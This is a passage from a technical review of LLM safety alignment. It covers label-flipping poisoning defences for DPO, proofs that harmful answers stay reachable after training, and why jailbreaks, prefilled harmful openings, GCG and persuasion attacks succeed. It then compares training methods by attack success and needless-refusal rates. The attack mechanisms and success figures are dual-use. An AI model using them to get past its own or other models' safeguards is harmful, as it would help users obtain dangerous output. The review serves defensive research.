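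Trim-K's best result, 0.018, is against an attacker who flipped exactly the pairs it discards. An attacker who knew about the defence would flip different pairs. Only 42% of the targeted attack's flips were among the discarded pairs, so Trim-K removed about 20,000 false labels and 28,000 honest ones. The share of false labels in the remaining data fell from 30% to 25%, but the policy ended up further from the clean policy than it did with no defence.

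The penalty provided most of the protection against the targeted attack, reducing the drift from 0.289 to 0.130 without trimming. Adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.118.

These defences also do some harm when there is no attack. A developer who knew there was no attack could set K to zero, which would make both methods the same as DPO. If the developer still assumed 30% false labels, Trim-K moved the policy by 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K by 0.007. The penalty alone moved it by 0.069, more than flipping 30% of the labels at random moved it under ordinary DPO.

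### Smaller attacks and larger models

Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, flipping 5% to 30% of the labels. The figures below are divergences over just two answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

| | DPO, 5% flipped | Trim-K with penalty, 5% | DPO, 30% flipped | Trim-K, 30% | DPO with penalty, 30% | Trim-K with penalty, 30% |
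|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 30% of labels flipped, the penalty helped on all three datasets, and trimming added little. With 10% flipped, the penalty had almost no net effect on the Stanford data and did harm on the other two. With 5% flipped, ordinary DPO stayed closer to the clean policy than any version with the penalty. Many of the attacks in the previous section used 5% or less, so judging by these results, a developer facing a realistic attack might do better without this kind of defence.

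K is also hard to choose. In another test, with 20% of the labels flipped, the researchers picked the K that brought the policy closest to the clean one on held-out data. Without the penalty, they picked K = 0, meaning no trimming, in 16 of 18 cases. A real developer couldn't choose K this way because they would have no clean policy to compare with.

The paper's largest limitation is that its models are far simpler than real ones. Its only nonlinear policy has 272 adjustable weights on top of frozen features. With 30% of labels flipped, that policy's results followed the same pattern (lower is better): 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for the penalty, and 0.115 for Trim-K and the penalty together. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps improved the combined result to 0.106.

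In a full language model, flipping a label shifts the gradient by β(g_c − g_r), where g_c and g_r are the two answers' own gradients, and this shift changes as the model trains. Scores calculated at the start can therefore go out of date, and updating them requires computing separate gradients for every pair. The loss is also no longer convex, so a small gradient error no longer implies a similar final policy. Finally, the guarantee covers only flipped labels, so it doesn't apply to Rando and Tramèr's annotator, who writes new prompts containing a trigger.

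Trimming might also make DPO's other problems worse. Trim-K discards the pairs whose answers have the most different features, whereas Razin and colleagues' filter kept pairs with dissimilar answers. The two filters measure similarity differently, so Trim-K wouldn't always discard the pairs that the other filter would keep. But trimming a safety dataset could leave it with a higher proportion of the near-identical refusals that had made models refuse less.

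## Why harmful answers stay reachable after preference training

A model trained on clean labels can still give harmful answers. Researchers offer three explanations: preference training makes these answers less likely without removing them, it covers few kinds of prompt while competing with the training to be helpful, and it mainly changes the first words of an answer. More than one explanation can apply to the same model, but each requires a different fix.

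### Rewards lower a probability without removing it

The optimal policy for both RLHF and DPO reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r/β). This multiplier is positive for any finite reward, so the trained model can still give every answer that the reference model could.

A nonzero probability means little by itself, because a language model gives every answer some probability and preference training can multiply that probability by a tiny factor. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1.4 in favor of refusing cuts the probability of a harmful answer relative to a refusal by a factor of about a million. The practical question is whether an attacker can write a prompt that undoes this reduction.

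Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that such prompts exist under certain assumptions. They treat the unprompted model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P(text) = α P₋(text) + (1 − α) P₊(text)

Training may have made α very small. The proof also assumes that P₋ behaves badly on average, whatever text comes before. It further assumes that text from P₋ stays recognisably different from text from P₊, meaning that each new sentence from P₋ raises the log of P₋(text) / P₊(text) by more than some amount d on average.

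The rest is essentially Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)]

Each sentence in the style of P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly e^d or more, so a long enough prompt makes the whole model behave like P₋. A sufficient length, in sentences, is

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / d

where ε is how closely the model's average behaviour, scored from −1 to 1, must approach the bad level assumed for P₋. If α is one in a billion, ε is 0.01 and d is 5, six sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only 1.4 sentences to the formula, and picking the best-behaved of 100 answers adds 0.9. A fixed safety instruction raises the required length in proportion to its own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals have the same effect, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

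Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues approximated it with a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat fine-tuned to show an undesirable trait, such as low agreeableness. Text from the copy shifted the ordinary chat model towards the trait after about three sentences, close to the length their fitted values predicted. The estimated d was five times as large for the chat model as for the pretrained one. From this they conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

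The proof depends heavily on P₋ staying bad after any prompt. A model that had learned to refuse when a prompt contains harmful text might have no such component. The proof also builds its prompt from text sampled from P₋, so an attacker who wants dangerous instructions might need to start with similar material. Making a model disagreeable is much easier than getting it to reveal information that its developer specifically trained it to withhold.

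### Counting harmful answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by dividing each prompt into a concept (what the request is about) and a query (how the user phrases it). The attacker can change only the query. Su et al. assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that harmful answers remain possible after safety training, and that rephrasing can move the model's distribution over answers by a distance of up to ε. The attack succeeds if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. At p = 0.001, the attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average to get a harmful answer.

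For a model drawn at random from those that training might produce, the chance that a successful prompt exists is at least

1 − γ × [1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))]

Here n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a grows with the number of harmful answers. The factor γ measures how densely the trained models cluster in the region where they are too safe for the attacker to overcome, compared with an even spread over all possible distributions.

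Su and colleagues argue that harmful answers far outnumber the safe ones that people can write, which makes a successful attack likely. But a model can put nearly all of its probability on a few refusals. If training reliably produces such models, γ becomes huge and the bound can drop below zero, where it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that harmful answers survive training. To support this assumption, they cite experiments that drew harmful answers from safety-trained models just by changing the sampling settings.

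Neither proof shows how hard it is to find a working prompt for a particular commercial model, or whether that prompt would get past a separate filter. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) studies a different kind of limit, the highest reward a policy can earn at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Picking the best of N sampled answers comes close to that limit, but an attacker can still get harmful answers from a policy that reaches it.

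### A safer reference for harmful prompts

Su and colleagues blame the KL penalty for keeping harmful answers available, since it pulls the policy towards a reference model that still gives them. Their variant, E-RLHF, changes the penalty for harmful prompts to

β × KL(π(· | x), π_ref(· | x_s))

where x is the original prompt and x_s is a safer version, such as the same prompt with an instruction to follow ethical standards. Only the reference model sees the instruction. The optimal policy becomes proportional to π_ref(y | x_s) exp(r/β), so it starts from a safer distribution.

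In the earlier example with two refusals and one harmful answer, the optimal policy at β = 1 cut the harmful answer's probability from 20% to 1.6%. If the instruction lowered that probability to 2% in the reference model, the optimal policy would still give the harmful answer about 0.13% of the time.

Su and colleagues tested E-DPO, which makes the same substitution in DPO's reference probabilities. The table shows average attack success across direct requests and ten kinds of attack, for two sets of harmful requests, and a score out of 10 for general conversation.

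| | HarmBench | AdvBench | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% | 6.8 |
| E-DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% | 6.6 |

E-DPO matched or beat DPO against every attack, but its conversation quality was slightly lower on MT-Bench, which doesn't measure needless refusals. Adding the instruction to harmless prompts as well as harmful ones made the model less safe. The gains are useful but modest, since more than a third of the attempts on HarmBench still succeeded.

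### Competing objectives and gaps in coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these objectives into conflict. For example, a prompt might include a harmless-looking instruction that the model would have to break in order to refuse. The second weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more languages, formats and subjects than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

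They tested these ideas by trying attacks on each weakness against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of early 2023. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of 32 harmful requests and Claude answered none. At least one of the 28 attacks worked for every request on both models. The best single attack on each model succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 84% of those to Claude.

Control experiments support the idea of competing objectives. Two simple attacks gave GPT-4 instructions that conflicted with refusing, and they succeeded on 22% and 25% of requests. Similar instructions without the conflict succeeded on 6% and 0%.

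Mismatched generalisation helps explain why a more capable model can be easier to attack. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in an unusual format, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of them, mostly because it couldn't read them. GPT-4 could read them, and it gave harmful answers to 34%. Training against a particular attack didn't solve the general problem. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, and even refused a harmless question in the same format, but other attacks still worked.

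Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't resolve competing objectives, because RLHF's KL penalty builds a trade-off into training. This seems too strong, because a large enough reward gap can outweigh the penalty, as in the million-to-one example. Removing the penalty wouldn't end the competition either, since developers would still reward helpfulness.

The researchers couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic trained these models, so their evidence is indirect. Peláez-González and colleagues call the idea that these two weaknesses explain jailbreaks a prominent hypothesis, but consider the causes not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation further by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time.

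### Safety in the opening words

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.5, and the rest follows it with a probability of 0.8. Cutting the first probability to one in a million makes the whole answer extremely rare. But if the answer starts with that token, the rest still follows 80% of the time.

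Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models come close to this pattern. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The researchers then took pretrained Llama 2 and Gemma models, which had no safety training, and started their answers with a few words of refusal. The most effective opening cut the rate of harmful answers from 69% to 2% for Llama 2 and from 85% to 1% for Gemma. Learning to start with a refusal is therefore almost enough to make a model look safe.

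To see whether safety training had taken this shortcut, they compared safety-trained models with their pretrained versions as both read the same harmful answers. At each position k they measured

KL(π_aligned(· | x, first k − 1 tokens), π_base(· | x, first k − 1 tokens))

For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to 0.5.

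Llama 2 7B Chat produced harmful content 42% of the time when its response was started with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when it was started with the first 40. An attacker can set these tokens directly only on an open model or through an interface that allows it. However, some jailbreaks make the model more likely to generate a compliant opening itself, and repeated random sampling can produce one by chance.

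### Why later words change less

Qi and colleagues suggest that harmful answers stay reachable partly because of the training data. People rarely write example answers that start to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never starts a harmful answer that it would need to break off.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on gradients. A model picks each token by turning scores, called logits, into probabilities. If a training token has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. This is 0.9 for a surprising token with p = 0.1 but 0.01 for an expected one with p = 0.99. After "I cannot", a pretrained model already expects the rest of a refusal, so training on those later words produces only small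 gradients.

Lyu and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO barely change later positions if the pretrained model is nearly certain of each later token and the training steps are small enough. Their measurements only partly support the first condition. In two Llama models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. The average derivative is then still about 0.5, so later words should give a weaker but not negligible signal.

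Bach and colleagues argue that the problem affects supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO alike, because all three build their training signal from token probabilities. Their theorem doesn't cover RLHF, so it doesn't prove that RLHF is equally shallow. But PPO and GRPO multiply each token's advantage by the gradient of its log probability, so the factor 1 − p appears there too, and switching from DPO to RLHF probably wouldn't remove the effect.

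They also identified tokens that were more probable under the pretrained model than under the safety-trained one, and trained models to give these tokens lower scores after harmful prompts. When an answer had already begun to comply, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 90% to 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 86% to 44% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on a general knowledge test changed by less than one percentage point across four models, but that test doesn't measure whether models refuse harmless requests.

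### Training a model to recover midway

Qi and colleagues tried a more direct fix, further training Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, they placed between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal and trained the model to write the refusal from there. They mixed in harmless requests with the original model's own answers, to preserve its other abilities. Attack success rates on the 330 test requests fell substantially:

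| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Lyu and colleagues found that this training doesn't fully protect the rest of the answer. They started with a refusal, inserted part of a harmful answer at a random point, and let the model continue. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 2 7B Chat after three kinds of further training, with inserts of 25 and 100 tokens.

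| Further training | At the start, 25 | At the start, 100 | Within a refusal, 25 | Within a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery at the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery throughout | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

The last row shows Lyu and colleagues' own method. For each training example, it tests 32 positions, finds the one where continuing the harmful text is most likely relative to refusing, and trains the model to refuse from there. It also cut GCG's success rate from 34.5% on the original model to 2.5%. That test didn't include Qi and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show which works better against GCG. Placing text inside a refusal requires control over the model's output, and someone with that access to an open model could often change its weights instead.

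*ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. As a result, the trained model differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, most of all around the decision. Overwriting the decision could still make the reply safer or less safe, although training also made the reply more resistant.

### Why DPO's push towards refusal fades

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals. Its weight on a pair falls to 0.007 once the refusal's implicit reward exceeds the harmful answer's by 5, so further training on that pair barely changes the model, even if the refusal is still unlikely. They also warn that answers outside the pair may gain probability.

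Their method, DOOR, uses separate terms for the refusal and the harmful answer:

loss = −log π(refusal | prompt, first k harmful tokens) − (2/β) log σ(−β log(π(harmful) / π_ref(harmful)))

The first term is recovery training, which keeps pushing until the refusal itself is likely. The second lowers the harmful answer's probability, with less force as that answer becomes rarer. A weighted version, W-DOOR, emphasises the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It weights each token by

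(π_DPO(token) / π_ref(token))^(1/τ)

where π_DPO is a model already trained with DPO. At τ = 5, a token that DPO made a hundred times more likely counts about 2.5 times as much as one it left unchanged.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, and lower is better in every column. AutoDAN automatically searches for readable attack text, and multi-turn attacks build up over a conversation. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless questions from the XSTest benchmark.

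| | Compliant opening | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| Recovery fine-tuning | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% | 44.0% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% | 40.4% |

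DPO did much worse than recovery fine-tuning when the answer began with compliance, but about as well against the other attacks. Most of DOOR's improvement on compliant openings therefore seems to come from the recovery examples, while the extra term helps more against GCG and AutoDAN. Representation rerouting, which changes the model's internal representations to block harmful output, did best against every attack except compliant openings. Zhao and colleagues tested representation rerouting using a published model, so its training data differed from that of the other models.

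DOOR left needless refusals almost unchanged, while W-DOOR raised them by about 3 percentage points and DPO by nearly 5. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model learned to refuse after innocent text because some of the randomly chosen openings contained nothing harmful yet. In runs on the smaller Gemma 2 2B, longer training often reduced both needless refusals and harmful answers.

### Losses as measures of separation

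Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, find a similar weakness in DPO by a different route. They show that several training losses estimate how different the preferred answers are from the rejected ones. For KTO, the lowest possible loss is

1 − TV(preferred answers, rejected answers)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. DPO's lowest loss corresponds to no standard measure. In a simulation with two normal distributions moving apart, it levelled off sooner than total variation or KL divergence. Haldar and colleagues conclude that DPO is less able to register the large separation that safety training needs. The simulation is far simpler than a language model, though, and since they treat RLHF and DPO as equivalent, their argument gives no reason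 to prefer RLHF.

Their advice about data is easier to apply. In ordinary preference data, both answers to a harmless prompt usually comply, and one is better. They recommend using a refusal as the rejected answer for harmless prompts, while still preferring refusals for harmful ones. In their experiments, this separated harmful from harmless prompts more clearly inside the model and improved resistance to jailbreaks. The harmless-prompt pairs also directly discourage needless refusals, which recovery examples on harmful prompts can't do.

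## How training methods compare against jailbreaks and further training

When researchers train one model in several ways and attack each version, no method is always the most resistant. DPO beats supervised fine-tuning in some of these comparisons and loses in others, and differences in the training answers explain much of the disagreement. Several of the safest models also refuse many harmless requests, so an attack success rate means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

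### Reinforcement learning with reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers has more chances to recognize that a disguised request is harmful. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 2.5 1.5B to do this. Their method, TARS, starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on about 3,600 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then uses GRPO to train the model on 2,000 prompts. An automatic moderation tool provides the reward for harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, the reward comes from a reward model that scores how well the answer does the task.

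Training needed harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. With harmful prompts alone, the reward quickly levelled off, the model's reasoning got shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts that look dangerous reduced needless refusals without making the model less safe.

Kim and colleagues compared TARS with three alternatives that used the same prompts and a similar amount of computation: more supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, DPO with an added supervised term, and reinforcement learning without reasoning. They trained each version on five mixtures of prompts, from 10% to 90% harmful, and attacked the resulting models with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and PAP, which disguises requests with persuasive language. TARS gave the best trade-off between resisting attacks and answering the harmless questions in XSTest. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO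 barely became safer as the share of harmful prompts rose.

With an even mixture, the published breakdown implies that GCG succeeded on about 10% of requests against TARS and 18% against the supervised model. For PAIR, the rates were about 6% against TARS and between 26% and 31% against the supervised model. Of the two runners-up, supervised training with reasoning held up better than reinforcement learning without it against GCG, but worse against PAIR.

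The GCG figures probably overstate how well the reasoning models resist attack. Under GCG, the model sometimes wrote a harmful answer in its reasoning and then refused. The evaluation counted this as a successful defence because it judged only the text after the reasoning. But GCG needs the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can also read the reasoning.

General reasoning skill doesn't seem to be enough to make a model safe. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Phi-4 trained for general reasoning. Both did significantly worse on safety than models the researchers had trained specifically to reason about harmful requests.

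### Consistency training and DPO on Gemini

Consistency training teaches a model that refuses a plain harmful request to refuse a disguised version of it too. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the method. In the first, the model answers the plain request, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it to give the same refusal to the disguised one. The second instead trains the model's internal activations on the disguised prompt to match those on the plain prompt.

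The researchers built DPO pairs from the same material, with the refusal as the chosen answer and the model's harmful answer to the disguised request as the rejected one. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on refusals from the previous generation of the model. Each training set contained roughly 800 to 1,300 disguised requests that the model had answered despite refusing the plain versions.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off, DPO and consistency training on answers reduced attack success about equally, from 57.5% to 5.8% and 5.7% respectively, averaged over two sets of attacks. Both models also refused about a quarter of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 6%. Matching activations caused far fewer of these needless refusals (12%) but left attack success at 38%. Training on the older model's refusals resulted in 13% attack success and 15% needless refusals, a balance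 some developers might prefer.

The ranking changed on smaller models. For Gemma 3 4B, training on the older refusals gave the lowest average attack success (11%), followed by DPO (22%) and consistency training (27%). For Gemma 3 27B, DPO gave lower attack success than consistency training (10% against 15%), but the DPO model refused about twice as many harmless requests.

These refusal rates come from only 86 and 105 test requests, so small differences between methods mean little. The training data also contained no harmless requests, which developers normally add to prevent this side effect. The result doesn't hold for sycophancy, where Irpan and colleagues used a similar training method. Before this training, Gemini resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions. DPO lowered that to 73%, while consistency training on answers raised it to 89%.

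### Supervised training against DPO

*Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (Li, Wu and Liu, July 2026) found that supervised fine-tuning could make a model much safer than DPO did, but with a very high rate of needless refusals. The attack altered the spelling of 200 harmful requests, with up to 200 tries for each. Half of the harmful training prompts contained the same kinds of alteration. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to refuse the harmful prompts, while DPO taught them to prefer refusals over harmful answers they had given.

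On Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training cut attack success from 37.0% to 6.0%, while DPO cut it only to 35.5%. But supervised training also raised the refusal rate on harmless questions from 7.2% to 66.8%, while DPO left it unchanged. On two Qwen models, attack success was 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points lower with supervised training than with DPO. On Mistral 7B, attack success was slightly higher with supervised training (30.5%) than with DPO (28.0%), and the supervised model refused nearly three times as many harmless questions.

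The supervised runs used a learning rate 40 times as high as the DPO runs, but this probably doesn't explain the gap between them on Llama. Across six variants with different random seeds and learning rates, including DPO runs at up to 20 times the usual rate, attack success stayed between 34.0% and 44.5% for DPO and between 2.5% and 7.0% for supervised training. The small gap on Mistral is less certain, because attack success ranged from 20% to 37% across four DPO runs on that model with a smaller dataset and different seeds.

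A separate filter worked better than either method. When Li and colleagues used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to screen prompts, attack success fell to 10% on Llama and 7% on Mistral, and needless refusals rose by less than one point. Letting the model reason first also helped, lowering attack success on Qwen3 4B from 5.5% to 1.5%.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, got the opposite result from the same two methods. They trained pretrained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answer pairs with safety labels, then tested them on HarmBench's harmful requests. According to one judge model, supervised training on the chosen answers raised Llama 3 8B's rate of harmful answers from 87.5% to 93.5%, while DPO lowered it to 41.0%. According to a second judge model, the rate was 23.5% before training, 81.5%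 after supervised training and 28.5% after DPO. The two sets of scores differ on whether DPO reduced harmful answers, but both show far fewer after DPO than after supervised training.

A pilot experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They fine-tuned models on 30,000 chosen answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the models then refused only 8% to 17% of harmful requests. The chosen answer in this dataset is the less harmful of two, but it often still partly complies with the harmful request. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy that answer, including its flaws. DPO uses only the contrast between the two answers, so the model can still learn something about safety when the chosen answer is mediocre.

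The exact preference loss also mattered a great deal. In Yang and colleagues' tests without deliberately flipped labels, two losses designed for noisy labels lowered the first judge's rate for Llama sharply, rDPO to 6.0% and DR-DPO to 2.0%. Another, cDPO, lowered it only to 61.0%, worse than ordinary DPO's 41.0%. A model that refused everything would also score well on this measure, so even the lowest rates should be read with some caution.

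Hu and colleagues applied supervised safety training and then DPO, and measured the average success rate of 20 kinds of attack after each step. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 9.2% after supervised training and 1.0% after DPO. On Llama 2 7B, it fell from 26.0% to 9.1%, but translated requests still succeeded 26% of the time after DPO.

Their own method first teaches the model to reason about safety, then applies DPO, giving more weight to whichever part, the reasoning or the final answer, contributes more to the difference in harmfulness between the two responses. About 15% of the failures were cases in which sound reasoning preceded a harmful answer, or the reverse, and the weighting addresses these. On Llama 2, the method lowered the average to 3.4% and the rate for translated requests to 4.1%.

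### DPO against steering

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, September 2026) compared DPO with three steering methods on two Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B. All four methods used the same number of PKU-SafeRLHF training examples. The researchers then tested the models against a role-play attack and an attack whose instructions conflict with refusing.

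DPO was by far the safest method, followed by a newer technique called flow-based steering. The two simpler steering methods hardly changed the models' behaviour. Flow-based steering matched or beat DPO in some tests with small, carefully filtered datasets, but DPO kept improving as the researchers added data.

The table lists the main results on jailbreaks. The figures from Irpan and colleagues are averages over two tests, and those from Guan and colleagues are averages over three models and two attacks.

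| Study and model | Training | Attack success | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Supervised, with reasoning | 18% (GCG) | More at equal safety |
| | Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 10% (GCG) | Fewer at equal safety |
| Irpan and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | No further training | 57.5% | 6% |
| | Supervised, older refusals | 12.6% | 15% |
| | DPO | 5.8% | 26% |
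| | Consistency, answers | 5.7% | 25% |
| | Consistency, activations | 38.1% | 12% |
| Li and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | No further training | 37.0% | 7% |
| | Supervised | 6.0% | 67% |
| | DPO | 35.5% | 7% |
| Guan and colleagues, three models | No further training | 35.0% | 21% |
| | DPO | 2.2% | 28% |
| | Flow-based steering | 25.3% | 28% |

DPO's results differ widely between the two studies (35.5% and 2.2%), even though both include Llama 3.1 8B. Part of the gap comes from the attacks, because Li and colleagues allowed up to 200 tries per request and Guan and colleagues used a single version of each attack. The training data also differed. Comparisons within each study are safer, but they still depend on how each method was trained. Consistency training, for example, used disguised requests that resembled some of those in the test.

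Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with their weighted form of DPO at five learning rates. Average attack success was 7.6% at the lowest rate, 0.6% at the second highest and 6.9% at the highest. At the highest rate, accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell to 26%, about the same as guessing. A researcher who tuned one method carefully and left the other at default settings could produce a similar gap in attack success between them.

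### Small targeted datasets and the source of the answers

A few thousand well-chosen preference pairs can make an already trained model much safer. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) built the Egida dataset by combining 2,949 harmful requests with 18 styles of attack and two further rewritings. For each of four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, they kept the prompts that the model had answered unsafely. Each pair had the model's unsafe answer as the rejected response and a safe answer from Mistral or Phi as the chosen one.

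This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. After DPO on the full set, attack success fell by 10 to 30 percentage points on topics and attack styles absent from the training data. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except on Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept improving steadily. The researchers estimated that the largest runs would cost about $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones.

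The number of pairs mattered more than the variety of attacks or topics in them, and the model's family mattered more than its size. After training on only 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was safer than the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. But Llama was more prone to needless refusals. With close to 4,000 pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama refused more than 20% of harmless requests that looked toxic. With 50,000 pairs, the smaller Llama refused 35% of such requests and 70% of a harder set. The larger Qwen stayed stable even with 100,000 pairs.

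The source of the answers can matter as much as their number. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on pairs of answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts. Only the source of the answers and the method of choosing between them varied. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered in a way that GPT-4o rated as fully harmful.

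| Source of the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer chosen, model's own rejected | 56 | 52 | 66 |
| Larger model's answer chosen, model's own rejected | 50 | 62 | 68 |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 30 | 5 | 39 |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 27 | 25 | 41 |
| Best and worst of the model's own answers | 16 | 3 | 29 |

When the researchers applied the same recipes to general data, scores on five tests of general ability hardly differed between these kinds of pairs. A developer who used such tests to choose a recipe could therefore pick one that is bad for safety.

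When each training pair combined an answer from GPT-4o with one from the model itself, DPO's loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple classifier could also tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of what makes an answer safe. DPO would then have given those pairs less weight, so the model would have learned little more from them. The researchers couldn't identify which feature distinguished the answers. In one series of tests, matching the answers' average length lowered attack success only from 51% to 49%, and matching their relevance or cleaning up their formatting didn't help either.

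Some of the damage may have occurred because the stronger model's answer won automatically in the first two rows, whether or not it was safer. A reward model picked both answers in the third and fifth rows, so comparing those rows is a better test of whether mixing sources does harm. The difference between them is much smaller, and on Mistral it is two requests. A second measure, which looks for refusal phrases, reverses the order on Mistral, with 12% for the mixed pairs and 68% for the model's own.

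Egida's success is also evidence against a general rule of avoiding other models' answers, since none of its chosen answers came from the model being trained. Its builders selected safe answers and paired them with unsafe ones, which probably helped. The models trained on it had also already been through extensive safety training. A developer has good reason to use the model's own answers where possible, but checking that the chosen answer is safe may matter more.

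### What harmless fine-tuning undoes

Safety training can also wear off when someone trains the model further for an unrelated purpose. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Alpaca-Cleaned, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, then repeated the attacks without redoing the DPO training or recalculating the steering.

| Before → after fine-tuning | Role-play attack | Attack that conflicts with refusing | Needless refusals |
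|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| Flow-based steering | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

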